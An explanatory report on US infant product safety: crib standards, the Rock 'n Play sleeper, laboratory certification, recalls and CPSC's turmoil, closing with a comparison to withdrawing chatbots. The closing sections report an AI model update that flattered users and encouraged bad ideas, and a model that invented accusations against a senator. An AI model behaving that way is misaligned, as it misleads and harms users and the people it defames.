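- **Climbing:** repeated impacts load the side rails, as a child climbing on the outside might.
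- **Falling and kicking:** a set number of slats must each withstand 80 pounds of force.

The shaking test came from Canada's crib regulations, and the slat test was based on a European one. CPSC says the shaking test represents 18 months of use by one child. That is about 33 shakes a day, which is not extreme for a toddler trying to get out. But most cribs serve two or three children, and some are used for 15 years or longer.

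CPSC and ASTM disagreed about whether a technician could retighten a crib's screws partway through the sequence of tests. ASTM's standard allowed it, and one commenter defended this, arguing that the tests already compressed a crib's use and abuse into a short time. CPSC removed the provision because loose screws had contributed to at least ten deaths. When CPSC took part in a trial of the full sequence on one crib, a nut that held the mattress support loosened by several turns and left a gap of about three millimetres, which exceeded the one-millimetre limit.

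One crib is a small sample, but CPSC's reasoning is sound. Retightening would hide damage that builds up from one test to the next, and parents may not notice a loose screw or be able to reach it. The old rule had instructed owners to keep the bolts tight, but the new one required a crib to remain safe even if they did not.

Some commenters also wanted cribs to be impossible to assemble incorrectly. CPSC decided that laboratories could not test for every possible mistake, so the rule instead requires key parts either to fit only in the right position or to have markings that are conspicuous if the parts are assembled incorrectly.

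### Cribs already in use

Most product standards, including the new car seat standards, apply only to goods made after a certain date, but Congress applied the new crib standard to existing cribs too. From 28 June 2011, nobody could make a crib that failed the standard or sell one, even second-hand. From 28 December 2012, child care facilities and hotels could not provide one for a child to use. Families could keep the cribs they already owned.

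Child care centres objected to the cost. CPSC estimated that they might have to replace about 774,000 cribs for $387 million, or $500 each, and that they normally replaced only about 77,000 a year. The centres argued that their staff watched sleeping babies and checked the cribs. CPSC replied that the law gave it no power to exempt them, and that it knew of at least 11 injuries in child care cribs that had sent infants to emergency departments. But it gave the centres and hotels two years to comply, while manufacturers and shops had six months.

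Centres could not have their old cribs tested and keep using them, because the tests destroy the crib. CPSC also rejected the kits that some manufacturers had supplied to lock drop sides in place, because owners could remove them and CPSC preferred design changes to relying on adults to be careful.

The duty to replace old cribs was a response to deaths like Danny Keysar's, but it may not have covered the product that killed him. The 2010 rule applies to rigid cribs. Mesh-sided play yards received their own standard in 2012, which applies only to new play yards. If the Travel-Lite counted as a play yard, section 104 would not have required a child care home to replace a similar old product.

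### The Rock 'n Play

In October 2009, Fisher-Price launched the Rock 'n Play, a sleeper that held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle. It had no injury reports at launch, while cribs had decades of them by 2010. A company designer had proposed the sleeper the year before, remembering that a pediatrician once suggested an incline for her son, who slept badly. Earlier sleep products were generally flat or nearly so, and the American Academy of Pediatrics had recommended a firm crib mattress for infant sleep since 2005.

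Three times before the launch, Fisher-Price's internal safety committee, which had no medical members, raised the need to research the baby's position. In October 2008 it rated the design unacceptable until the company dealt with the question. The company consulted one doctor, a family physician, and had parents try the sleeper at home with 62 infants. It never completed research showing that the angle was safe for sleep. Kitty Pilarz, who chaired the safety committee, told congressional investigators that researchers usually study dangers and rarely set out to show that something is safe. She said the company had relied on what it knew about angles in other products, including car seats.

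In 2010 CPSC proposed a bassinet standard with a maximum angle of five degrees, which would have ruled out Fisher-Price's inclined sleeper, the Rock 'n Play. Fisher-Price asked for a change to accommodate it. CPSC left inclined sleepers out of the bassinet standard and suggested that ASTM write a separate one. A Fisher-Price engineer, Mike Steinwachs, led the ASTM committee that wrote it. The standard, published in May 2015, set a maximum angle of 30 degrees, the same as the Rock 'n Play's. ASTM had no written rationale for the number. CPSC officials recalled that early discussions had started from a 45-degree limit for car seats, which was then lowered to add a safety margin.

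The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) then nearly made that limit law under Section 104. In April 2017, according to its *Safety Standard for Infant Sleep Products* (2021), the agency proposed to adopt the ASTM standard with one change, to the definition of an accessory. By then it knew of 657 incidents with inclined sleepers, including 14 deaths, and it judged that the standard otherwise addressed the main hazards. The law allowed CPSC to set a lower angle, but nobody had yet done the research that would have justified one.

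Canada had no standard for inclined sleepers either, but Health Canada assessed the Rock 'n Play as a bassinet and would not let Fisher-Price market it for sleep. The company tested a new description, "soother", on expectant mothers and found it made them less interested in buying the product. In July 2011 it decided to stop selling the Rock 'n Play in Canada.

In 2013, a pediatrician in the United States wrote to Fisher-Price to warn that routine sleep in its inclined sleeper was unsafe. The company replied that the product "complies with all applicable standards". That was probably true, but no American standard at the time limited the angle of an inclined sleeper.

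### From the first deaths to a ban

Fisher-Price learned in December 2012 of a 15-week-old baby who had died in a Rock 'n Play the year before. In February 2018 it told CPSC of 14 deaths but denied that the product had caused any of them, pointing instead to extra bedding and babies who had rolled over. Its consultants calculated that the risk of death was lower in the Rock 'n Play than in cribs and bassinets. CPSC rejected the comparison, partly because it overstated the risk of cribs by undercounting those in use, many of which families hand down or buy second-hand.

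CPSC then paid $248,000 for a study by Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher. Her team found that babies had to work their abdominal muscles much harder on an incline. A baby who rolled face down would tire more quickly than on a flat surface and might then suffocate. Some evidence also suggested that the incline made rolling over easier. The sleeper had been on the market for nearly ten years before anyone did this research.

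The recall came before the study was complete. In early 2019, CPSC accidentally sent *Consumer Reports* data that identified products by name, which the law normally prevented it from releasing. The magazine linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play and asked for comment at the start of April. Fisher-Price recalled the sleeper on 12 April, after selling about 4.7 million. The House committee later counted more than 50 deaths. The angle may not have caused all of them, since some babies had other risk factors, but Mannen's team concluded that none of the inclined products it tested was safe for infant sleep.

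CPSC's staff had meanwhile turned against the 2017 proposal. In June 2021 the agency issued a different rule, which took effect a year later. It covers any product marketed or intended for sleep by infants up to five months old that no other federal sleep standard covers. These products must meet the bassinet standard and have a sleep surface angled at no more than 10 degrees. A company that invents a new kind of infant bed therefore starts under an existing rule, much as Fisher-Price did in Canada. The rule also applies to flat products such as baby boxes and padded nests, which many small businesses sell.

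Congress went further for inclined sleepers and banned them. The Los Angeles Times' *Infant sleeper makers ignored safety warnings* (2021) reported that lawmakers threatened manufacturers with tougher laws at a hearing in June 2021. The Safe Sleep for Babies Act became law on 16 May 2022. Since 12 November 2022, it has been illegal to make for sale, import or sell sleepers for infants up to one year old that are inclined more than 10 degrees, regardless of when they were made.

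The act also covers products "designed" for sleep, a word that the 2021 rule lacks. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Ban of Inclined Sleepers for Infants* (2023) explains that padded sides, soothing sounds or night-time themes may count as evidence that a product is designed for sleep, however it is advertised. Inclined swings and rockers for awake babies can remain on sale if they are not designed, marketed or intended for sleep. One doctor who commented on the ban wanted these taken off the market too, because babies fall asleep in them anyway.

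## Testing and certification before a children's product is sold

The crib standard sets out what a crib must withstand. The CPSIA also sets out how a company must show, before selling a crib, that it meets the standard. Suppose a small American company designs a painted wooden crib with a plastic teething rail and hires a factory in Vietnam to make it. As the importer, the company must have the crib tested and certify it. If the factory were in the United States, those duties would fall on the manufacturer.

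### Finding the rules

The company first has to work out which rules apply. For a new crib, the main one is the 2025 edition of ASTM's standard. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2026), a new edition becomes law 180 days after ASTM notifies CPSC, unless the agency finds that it doesn't improve safety or sets a later date. Companies therefore have to follow ASTM's work as well as CPSC's. Few other people follow ASTM's work, and the 2025 edition drew only eight public comments, seven from students completing a class assignment.

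A crib's requirements depend on its design. Under the new edition, a full-size crib that folds for storage needs rails that lock automatically, and a laboratory must check for false latches, which look engaged but are not. These requirements come from the play yard standard and address the kind of collapse that killed Danny Keysar. A crib that converts into another product must also meet any standard for that product.

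Other rules limit what the crib is made of. CPSC's *Full Size Baby Cribs* gives lead limits of 90 parts per million (ppm) in paint and 100 ppm in any part a child can reach. Soft plastic parts may contain no more than 0.1% of any of eight phthalates, chemicals that make plastic flexible. Any mattress the company also sells has its own requirements, including flammability tests.

### Choosing a laboratory

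The company then needs a laboratory that CPSC has accepted. CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance* says there are more than 600 worldwide. The agency accepts each laboratory only for particular rules, so the one that tests the crib's structure may not be accepted to test its paint. The laboratories are private organisations, and CPSC's *Selecting a Third Party Laboratory* advises companies to get two or three itemised estimates. Because the company chooses and pays the laboratory, the laboratory has a commercial reason to keep the company happy.

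Several safeguards are meant to counter that pressure. CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* explains that a maker may not own, manage or control an independent laboratory that tests its products. The laboratory must also be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard that covers technical competence and protection from commercial and financial pressure. It must undergo periodic audits to stay on CPSC's list.

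A manufacturer may use its own laboratory only if CPSC accepts it as "firewalled". The agency must find that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must also protect its results from the manufacturer's influence and immediately report any attempt to influence them. Separate conditions apply to laboratories in which a government has a stake of 1% or more. For example, other government authorities may not give these laboratories' results more weight than those of competing laboratories.

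The laboratory's customers have some duties. Under the rules in CPSC's *Initial Testing*, our crib company must train the relevant staff not to pressure laboratories and have those staff sign a statement that they took the training. It must also tell them how to report such pressure to CPSC confidentially.

The safeguards have sometimes failed for years. CPSC publishes a list of laboratories it has removed, most of them because they closed, merged, withdrew or did not respond to an audit. A few cases are much more serious. In 2024 CPSC permanently withdrew its acceptance of Bay Area Compliance Laboratories in Dongguan, China, after finding that it had fraudulently used another laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 test reports over roughly ten years.

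In January 2026 CPSC (2026) announced the removal of four more laboratories in China. Investigators had found falsified reports at one, and two had not disclosed that their accreditation had been suspended or revoked. The fourth had certified furniture that later failed independent tip-over tests, and CPSC found systemic faults in how it tested bassinets, bath seats and infant walkers. Companies that relied on any of the four had to have their products retested elsewhere.

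Even routine information can be slow to reach CPSC. One laboratory closed in spring 2024 but stayed on the accepted list for about 18 months. In another case, an email from Amazon led the agency to ask China's accreditation body about a laboratory, which turned out to be no longer accredited. These cases can't show how common bad testing is, because nobody routinely repeats the laboratories' work, but they suggest that accreditation and audits are weak protection against deliberate fraud. Removal from the list ends a laboratory's business in American children's products, but the threat of it deters only laboratories that expect to be caught.

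### Samples and results

The laboratory must test samples from at least the first production batch. No fixed number of samples applies to every product, but they must represent the untested cribs and give the company "a high degree of assurance" that those cribs comply too. CPSC's *Periodic Testing* suggests that one unit might be enough for a production run of 1,000 but not for one of a million.

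CPSC also warns importers about "golden samples", good specimens from a factory that later switches to worse materials. Even when the factory is honest, a sample may miss a problem. The agency describes ten supposedly identical necklaces, of which eight had no detectable lead in the clasp and two had many hundreds of ppm. A laboratory would have had an 80% chance of missing the lead if it tested one necklace from that group, and about a 47% chance if it tested three.

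Test results have a margin of error. If a laboratory measures 90 ppm of lead in a part, give or take 20 ppm, the true level may be as high as 110 ppm, which is above the legal limit. CPSC advises that the company may then need to test more samples or may be unable to certify the product. It recommends choosing materials that test well below the limit.

### Testing a part once for many products

A crib company doesn't have to commission every test itself. A paint supplier, for example, can send its paint to an accepted laboratory, and every manufacturer that buys the paint can rely on the result. CPSC (2011) issued the rule that allows this so that companies could test wherever testing was easiest and cheapest.

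The rule works well for chemical tests, because lead in a plastic pellet will still be there after the pellet is made into a teething rail. It does not work for strength tests. CPSC's *Component Part Testing* explains that a laboratory needs the finished product for any test of how the parts hold together. For example, a supplier's test of a bolt can't show whether the bolt will work loose in a particular crib.

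A company that relies on a supplier's test result must take "due care", which rules out wilful ignorance. It must have access to the test documents and take some step to confirm that they are valid, such as calling the laboratory, visiting the factory or testing a few samples itself. These checks matter more for a shared part than for a single product, because one false report on a popular paint could let lead into many companies' cribs and toys.

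Laboratories can also save money by testing several materials in one mixture. CPSC gives the example of a doll made from three plastics, which contribute 50%, 30% and 20% of the mixture. If the mixture contains 40 ppm of lead, all of it might have come from one plastic, so the laboratory divides 40 by each plastic's share. The results, 80, 133 and 200 ppm, are the most lead each plastic could contain. The first plastic passes, but the other two might exceed the 100 ppm limit, so they need further testing.

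### The certificate, the label and the card

Once the crib has passed, the company writes a Children's Product Certificate. A laboratory's report supports the certificate but can't replace it, and an importer can't simply pass on a certificate from the foreign factory. CPSC requires seven pieces of information:

1. a description of the product precise enough to match the certificate to that product and no other
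2. every children's product safety rule that the certificate covers
3. the name, address and telephone number of the importer or American manufacturer
4. the contact details of the person who keeps the test records
5. the date and place of manufacture
6. the date and place of testing
7. the laboratory that did the tests

The company gives the certificate to the retailer or distributor but doesn't have to show it to parents. It must keep the certificate and test records for at least five years.

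Parents who buy a crib get a tracking label and a registration card. The label is a permanent mark on the crib and its packaging that gives the source, the date of manufacture and a batch or run number. If a slat breaks, an investigator can use the label to identify other cribs from the same batch. Danny Keysar's mother had asked for the postage-paid card, which helps in a recall only if the owner sends it in.

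The agency never approves the crib, and according to CPSC's *Online Sellers Safety Guide FAQs*, manufacturers, importers and resellers do not need a licence from it. A company whose crib has a proper certificate may print "Meets CPSC Safety Requirements" on the box, but not "CPSC-approved".

### Electronic filing of certificates

Until July 2026, importers only had to have their certificates ready in case CPSC asked for them. Since 8 July, most importers of regulated products have had to submit the certificate data electronically through the customs service before the goods enter the country. CPSC uses the data to choose which shipments to inspect (CPSC, 2026).

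The filing rule applies to children's products and other regulated goods, and National Law Review's *Is Your Business Prepared for CPSC eFiling?* (2025) notes that it has no exemption for low-value shipments. This matters for parcels that foreign sellers send directly to American homes, because they bypass the shops that might have asked for a certificate. Nordqvist's *US product safety e-filing rules reach foreign-trade zone shipments in January* (2026) gives 8 January 2027 as the deadline for goods leaving a foreign-trade zone, where companies can hold imports before they formally enter the American market.

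American manufacturers don't have to file certificates, but they must follow the new rules on what a certificate contains. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Certificate content*, now requires each certificate to include a unique identifier, such as a model number or barcode number.

With electronic filing, the agency now has the certificate information before the goods arrive. Because each certificate names the laboratory, the agency should be able to look for shipments that depend on a laboratory it no longer trusts. Electronic filing adds no new tests, however, and certification is still not pre-market approval. A forged laboratory report can still support a filing that looks normal. After five months, it is too early to say whether the system keeps more dangerous products out.

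### When the company must test again

A certificate covers the product that the laboratory tested, so after a material change the company must test again and issue a new certificate. CPSC's *Material Change Testing* defines a material change as a change in the design, the manufacturing process or the source of a part that could affect whether the product meets the rules.

A manufacturer that changes a children's product after certification often needs to repeat only some of the tests. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission gives the example of a painted wooden toy car with metal axles. If the manufacturer changes paint supplier, only the paint needs a new test. If it changes axle supplier, the whole car may need testing again, because a new axle might come off and choke a child. For a crib, a new kind of bolt would probably mean repeating the structural tests. Moving production to another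 factory requires new testing and certification even if the design stays the same, because equipment and working methods affect the finished product.

The company decides whether a change is material. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material change* (2012), a change is material if a manufacturer taking due care "knows, or should know" that it could affect compliance. A company therefore cannot avoid retesting by not asking its factory questions, but CPSC may learn of a wrong decision only after a crib has failed. Any rule requiring new tests after a chatbot update would need a similar standard for which updates are material.

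Products can also drift away from the standard without any deliberate change. A metal mould wears down, for instance, and the parts it makes slowly change shape. For products in continuous manufacture, the law therefore requires periodic testing by an accepted laboratory. The longest permitted interval depends on what the manufacturer does between those tests:

| Longest interval | What the manufacturer must have |
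|---|---|
| One year | A written plan listing the tests, their timing and the number of samples |
| Two years | A written production testing plan, with its own tests and quality controls between the outside tests |
| Three years | Continued testing in a laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, which may be its own |

These are maximum intervals. CPSC expects more frequent tests when results vary widely or come close to a limit, or when a failure could kill someone. A product whose production runs all last less than a year needs no periodic testing. An importer with little control over the factory may have to test each shipment as if the product were new.

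### General-use goods and products with no standard

Products for general use, meaning those not primarily for children aged 12 or under, face lighter requirements. If a federal rule covers such a product, the manufacturer or importer must still certify it, but CPSC's *General Use Products Certification and Testing* allows any laboratory to do the testing, including the company's own. The company may test every unit or follow a "reasonable testing program". For example, a manufacturer can test an adult mattress for flammability in-house but must send a crib mattress to an accepted laboratory.

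To decide whether something is a children's product or a general-use product, CPSC considers its packaging and advertising, whether consumers commonly recognise it as intended for children, and CPSC staff's guidelines on age. It also considers the manufacturer's age label if the label is reasonable, but the manufacturer's description alone isn't decisive. If people over 12 are at least as likely to use the product as younger children, it is probably a general-use product.

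Third-party testing also depends on having a specific rule to test against. CPSC's *Rules Requiring Third Party Testing* lists the rules by product or hazard, from bassinets and bunk beds to button batteries. A new kind of children's product may not be among the products listed. A laboratory can still check it for lead, phthalates or small parts, where those rules apply, but has no federal test for how the product works. There was no such test for the angle of the Rock 'n Play, for example. Retailers can set stricter requirements than federal law, and many have their own safety programmes, but these requirements vary by retailer.

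## Injury reports, recalls and enforcement after sale

A crib that passes every required test can still injure a child, and a new kind of product may not have been subject to any required test. American law relies first on the companies that sell the products to find these dangers. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 requires them to tell CPSC what they learn after sale.

### What a company must report

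The duty to report applies to manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers. Under the U.S. Code, a company must report a product that violates a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Whether a defect's risk is substantial depends on factors such as how many defective products the company sold and how badly they could hurt someone. The company must report once it has information that "reasonably supports" one of these conclusions, even if it isn't certain.

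The law requires companies to report "immediately", which CPSC interprets as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, CPSC presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. The duty to report can apply even if nobody has been hurt. CPSC advises companies to report when in doubt, and many reports lead to no recall.

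The system works poorly when a company doesn't accept that its product is to blame, as with Fisher-Price and the Rock 'n Play. Late reporting can bring civil or criminal penalties. LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, notes that CPSC now reviews every recall for late reporting, including the quick voluntary ones it used to examine less closely.

### Hospitals and the public

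CPSC also has a source of injury data that doesn't depend on companies, the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). Staff and contractors at roughly 70 hospitals in 36 states read emergency room records and send CPSC the cases that involve consumer products, according to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026). The hospitals are a sample, so statisticians give each case a weight. If a hospital represents 50 hospitals of its size, one crib injury there adds 50 to the national estimate.

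This method suits common injuries, such as falls from bunk beds. The hospital sample may miss a product that injures a dozen children nationwide, or a baby found dead at home. The records also contain tens of thousands of errors a year. CPSC follows up with the patient or family in fewer than 1% of cases.

Parents, doctors and others can also report directly to SaferProducts.gov, a searchable public database that Congress ordered in 2008. These reports can reveal a pattern early, but a parent may be wrong about what caused an injury, and the number of reports depends partly on how many people have heard of the site.

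### What CPSC may publish

CPSC often knows about a danger before it can publicly name the product. Section 6(b) of the same act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, normally requires the agency to give a company 15 days' notice before publishing information that identifies the company. CPSC must consider the company's comments and take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and releasing it is fair. If the company still objects, CPSC must normally wait at least five more days, during which the company can ask a federal court to block publication.

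Reports that companies make under section 15(b) have extra protection from disclosure. CPSC must keep them secret unless it files a complaint about the product, reaches a written settlement, gets the company's consent or publishes a finding that public health and safety require releasing the report.

The limits on what CPSC can disclose don't apply when it has reasonable cause to believe that a product violates a safety rule, so it can speak more freely about a crib that fails the crib standard than about a new product that no standard covers, even if the new product is more dangerous. The limits also don't apply to the public database, so the public may be able to read a parent's complaint but not the manufacturer's report.

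Former officials disagree about how much harm Section 6(b) does. Elliot Kaye, a former CPSC chairman, told Congress in 2019 that "people die because of Section 6(b)", according to the National Association of Attorneys General. David Friedman, who once ran NHTSA, said that his agency could press for the recall of millions of Takata air bags because it was free to share what it knew. Nancy Nord, a former acting chairman of CPSC, replied that companies do not control what CPSC says. Supporters add that the rule protects companies from trial by media. Nord is right that the law gives companies no veto, and CPSC can shorten the wait in an emergency. But a small agency facing a possible lawsuit has a reason to negotiate over its wording, and people go on using the product in the meantime.

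### A recall, step by step

Suppose the crib company from the previous section learns that slats in one batch are cracking. It reports the defect and asks to use Fast Track, a programme for companies ready to carry out a recall within 20 working days. In return, CPSC staff skip the preliminary determination, their formal decision on whether the product is hazardous.

The company stops selling the crib and agrees on a corrective action plan with CPSC. It uses tracking labels to identify the affected batch and registration cards to find some of the owners. A notice under a recall order must normally include a photograph, the model number, the number of units, the dates of sale, any known injuries or deaths, and what owners should do. Voluntary recall notices contain much the same information.

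The company then repairs or replaces the cribs or refunds their owners. A company under a recall order could choose the remedy until 2008, when the CPSIA gave that choice to CPSC. The company reports its progress every month. Nobody may sell the recalled cribs, even second-hand.

If the company refuses to recall a product, CPSC can order a recall only after a formal hearing, or it can go to federal court if the hazard is imminent. It brought six administrative cases for mandatory recalls between 2010 and 2020. Most such cases last more than a year, and one took almost seven. CPSC can instead publish a warning without the company's agreement. It can use the warning to tell parents to stop using a product, but they don't get a refund as a result. LexBlog reports that the annual number of these warnings rose by more than 700% between 2021 and 2025.

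### How many products come back

Estimates of how well recalls work vary, mainly because studies count different things. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 closed cases, counting a unit as corrected if the company repaired, replaced, refunded or otherwise dealt with it. The figure includes units still in warehouses and shops, which are much easier to find than units in people's homes.

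For *Recall Reality* (2024), Kids In Danger requested progress reports for 96 children's products recalled in 2022 and received 34 with enough data to use. On average, companies had corrected 46% of all units (the report also gives this figure as 43%) but only 22% of those that had reached consumers. These averages weight each recall equally, regardless of how many units it covered.

CPSC withheld information from 23 of the missing reports because of section 6(b), and these tended to involve the largest recalls, including one of 2.2 million MamaRoo baby rockers. By contrast, 17 months of reports were available on a recall of 84 baby mirrors. Companies also fail to file reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only 61% of companies had submitted their monthly reports more than three-quarters of the time.

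Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) cites a much lower estimate, that people return or discard 6 to 10% of recalled products. Some owners never hear about the recall, some don't care, and others decide a refund is not worth the trouble.

| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CPSC workshop report | All units in 865 closed recall cases | 65% |
| Kids In Danger | All units in 34 recalls of children's products | 46% |
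| Kids In Danger | Units in consumers' hands, same recalls | 22% |
| Public Interest Network | Products returned or discarded (estimate) | 6–10% |

Kids In Danger concludes that 78% of the recalled products remain with consumers, but some families will have thrown theirs away without telling anyone. In a separate study of 32 recalls, CPSC found that about 25% of the people it believed were still using the products contacted the company. It noted that others may have changed how they used the product, so correction rates probably understate a recall notice's effect. Even so, these figures suggest that many dangerous products stay in homes after a recall.

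Recall completion rates are higher for cars. According to GAO, NHTSA reported in 2021 that owners had obtained repairs for 69% of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018. Manufacturers can usually find a car's owner because states register cars. States don't register car seats, and NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* doesn't include them.

### CPSC in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump dismissed Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka, the three Democratic commissioners of the agency that runs this system. They had just voted to keep representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, out of the agency's headquarters. A district court reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect again in July.

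That left two Republicans, Peter Feldman and Douglas Dziak. In August, they voted to delegate nearly all the commission's powers to its chairman, and Dziak then resigned. Feldman, the acting chairman, ran the agency alone for a year without a quorum, the minimum number of members the commission needs to act. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*, a legal guide, notes that no court had ruled on whether the delegation was lawful. A company could therefore have tried to challenge decisions he made under it.

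CPSC regained its quorum on 8 September 2026, when Brien Lorenze joined Feldman and another new commissioner, Karen Sessions, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Two weeks later, the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the 2025 dismissals. Bicycle Retailer's *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026) explains that the court relied on a June Supreme Court ruling that the president could dismiss FTC members at will. The district judge closed the commissioners' case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer's *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). Any future president can now replace commissioners whose decisions he or she dislikes, which makes CPSC less independent than Congress intended in 1972.

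The agency also lost nearly one in five career employees in the first 16 months of the administration, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records*. In 2025 the administration proposed moving CPSC's work into the health department with a budget of $135 million instead of $151 million, but CPSC remains a separate agency. ConsumerAffairs reported that the proposal would have reduced full-time staff to 459, from 569 in 2023.

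CPSC's leaders say the agency has become more effective. CPSC counted a record 542 recalls and warnings in 2025, 32% more than in 2024. It also counted about 26 million recalled units, compared with a yearly average of 15.9 million under President Biden, and sent online marketplaces more than 88,250 notices to take down listings. In October 2026, CPSC publicised a report in which its inspector general praised the leadership's willingness to "embrace change and act decisively". The report also listed risk management, resources and computer security among the agency's problems.

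*An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (Mays, 2026), an independent analysis, supports part of this account. Mays counted 422 recalls and calculated that there would have been 541 if every company named in a warning had cooperated. But he found that the number of recalled units had halved since 2024. He and CPSC probably counted units differently, since otherwise 2024 would have had about 52 million recalled units, more than three times the Biden-era average.

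Mays, a consultant who chairs ASTM's committee on consumer products, suggests that CPSC may be catching dangerous products before they spread. Nearly half the recalls in 2025 were for violations of federal rules, compared with about 14% between 2016 and 2020. Those 208 recalls involved only two minor injuries and no deaths, which fits his explanation. But violations are easier cases, because a failed test may be enough and section 6(b) isn't an obstacle, so a record number of them doesn't show that CPSC has become better at finding hazards that no rule covers. Mays adds that injuries and deaths linked to recalled products have stayed roughly steady.

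Critics focus more on what the agency has lost. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) reports that former staff fear it is weaker than ever. Two former commissioners say in CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died* that the cuts are hurting consumers. Both sides may be partly right, since a smaller agency can issue more recalls if it concentrates on simple violations and spends less on research and new rules.

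### Sellers beyond reach

Many of these violations involve goods that foreign sellers offer online. CPSC (2025) reported that nearly 66% of its recalls and warnings that year concerned Chinese products, up from just under half in 2024. Almost 92% of the Chinese products had links to online platforms such as Amazon, Temu and AliExpress.

The parenting website What to Expect counted 145 recalls of baby and children's products in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2015 (Deseret News, 2026). The recalled products included infant walkers and bath seats sold under brand names such as Uuoeebb and YCXXKJ. Sellers like these can be hard to find and may have no American office or assets, so CPSC has little to threaten them with. The agency can ask the platform to remove a listing, but the product may come back under another name, and Benjamin Hoffman, a pediatrician, compared the work to "whack-a-mole".

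McPherson's *Safety Expert Warns AI Ads Are Making It Unsafe To Buy Things* reports car seat technician Jamie Grayson's claim that Baby Trend was the only legitimate North American brand selling car seats on TikTok and that the others were untested counterfeits. This is one expert's judgment, not a survey, but anyone who buys an untested counterfeit gets none of the protection of Standard 213.

### The dispute over hospital records

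CPSC wants to replace NEISS with a larger, automated system in 2027. A contractor, Konza Health, would collect electronic records from 100 hospitals across all 50 states, filter them and send CPSC the data it needs. Including more hospitals and reducing manual work could improve the injury data and make it available sooner.

The objections concern the amount of data and the way CPSC sought it. KFF Health News found that Konza would receive identifiable records of all emergency patients and that its list of more than 10,000 conditions included vaccine reactions and contact with stingrays. Konza told hospitals they had to take part. Mass General Brigham in Boston refused, citing patient privacy.

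In August 2026, Feldman told Nextgov/FCW (in a report carried by Route Fifty) that the programme "has been and will remain" voluntary. He said CPSC would not collect data on stingray injuries, and that vaccines were relevant because the agency regulates child-resistant drug packaging. Senator Markey's office (2026) then published a letter asking CPSC to suspend the project. The letter noted that Konza had promised in its draft contract to delete identifiable records after 30 days, while Feldman had said the company would keep some contact details for up to six months.

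The dispute could damage CPSC's existing data. Mary Greeley Medical Center in Iowa, a long-standing NEISS hospital, signed up for the new system but began to reconsider after learning that its NEISS funding had ended. If enough hospitals leave the old system before the new one works, CPSC will find it harder to notice new hazards. Automated reports may also contain less detail, because hospital staff will no longer be trained in what CPSC needs to know. A broader programme that counted all types of injury at some of the same hospitals has already stopped after cuts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

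### Withdrawing a chatbot

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the product for every user at once, which no crib maker can do. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later and finished in about a day, without users having to send in a registration card or fit a replacement part.

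A company can take much longer to decide to withdraw a feature than to withdraw it. In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued the company over her son's suicide, Character AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime. Once the company had decided, the change took less than four weeks. The restriction depended on knowing who was under 18, so a teenager who passed as an adult could keep chatting. In January 2026, Meta said that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

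A company can restore a withdrawn chatbot just as quickly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because many complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Owners of a recalled crib may also want to keep it, but the company can't legally sell more of the recalled cribs.

These companies acted without a recall order and did not have to agree on a plan with a regulator or publish a recall notice giving the number of users affected and any known injuries. Brookings has proposed a recall power for companion chatbots. For a hosted chatbot, such a power could achieve a correction rate close to 100%, far above any rate in the table.

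Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are hard to recall once released, because anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer. In November 2025, Google removed its Gemma model from a public website after a senator complained that it had invented accusations against her, but people who had already downloaded the weights still had them. The developer of an open model can delete its own download page, but it usually has no list of users and no way to disable their copies, which others may have altered and passed on. A crib maker is in a better position, because old cribs wear out and can't be duplicated for free. Safety checks on open models therefore have to come mainly before release.

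### Who must report harm from a chatbot

No general federal law requires a chatbot company to report that its product may have injured a child. Section 15(b) would apply if the law treated the chatbot as a consumer product, but whether it does is far from settled. An AI toy is clearly a consumer product, so its maker already has a duty to report under that section.

Hospital data would not fill the gap. NEISS coders look for objects such as a ladder or a battery, and emergency room records will rarely mention a patient's conversations with a chatbot. The NEISS manual also excludes suicide attempts by adults.

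Chatbot companies may have much better evidence than hospitals, because they can examine the conversations. A crib maker has no comparable way to watch for problems in its customers' homes. In October 2025, OpenAI voluntarily published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, and some may have found it helpful.

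California's companion chatbot law, as passed in 2025, requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports are due annually from July 2027. They will not count injuries, and they will be too infrequent to alert anyone to a dangerous update within 24 hours.

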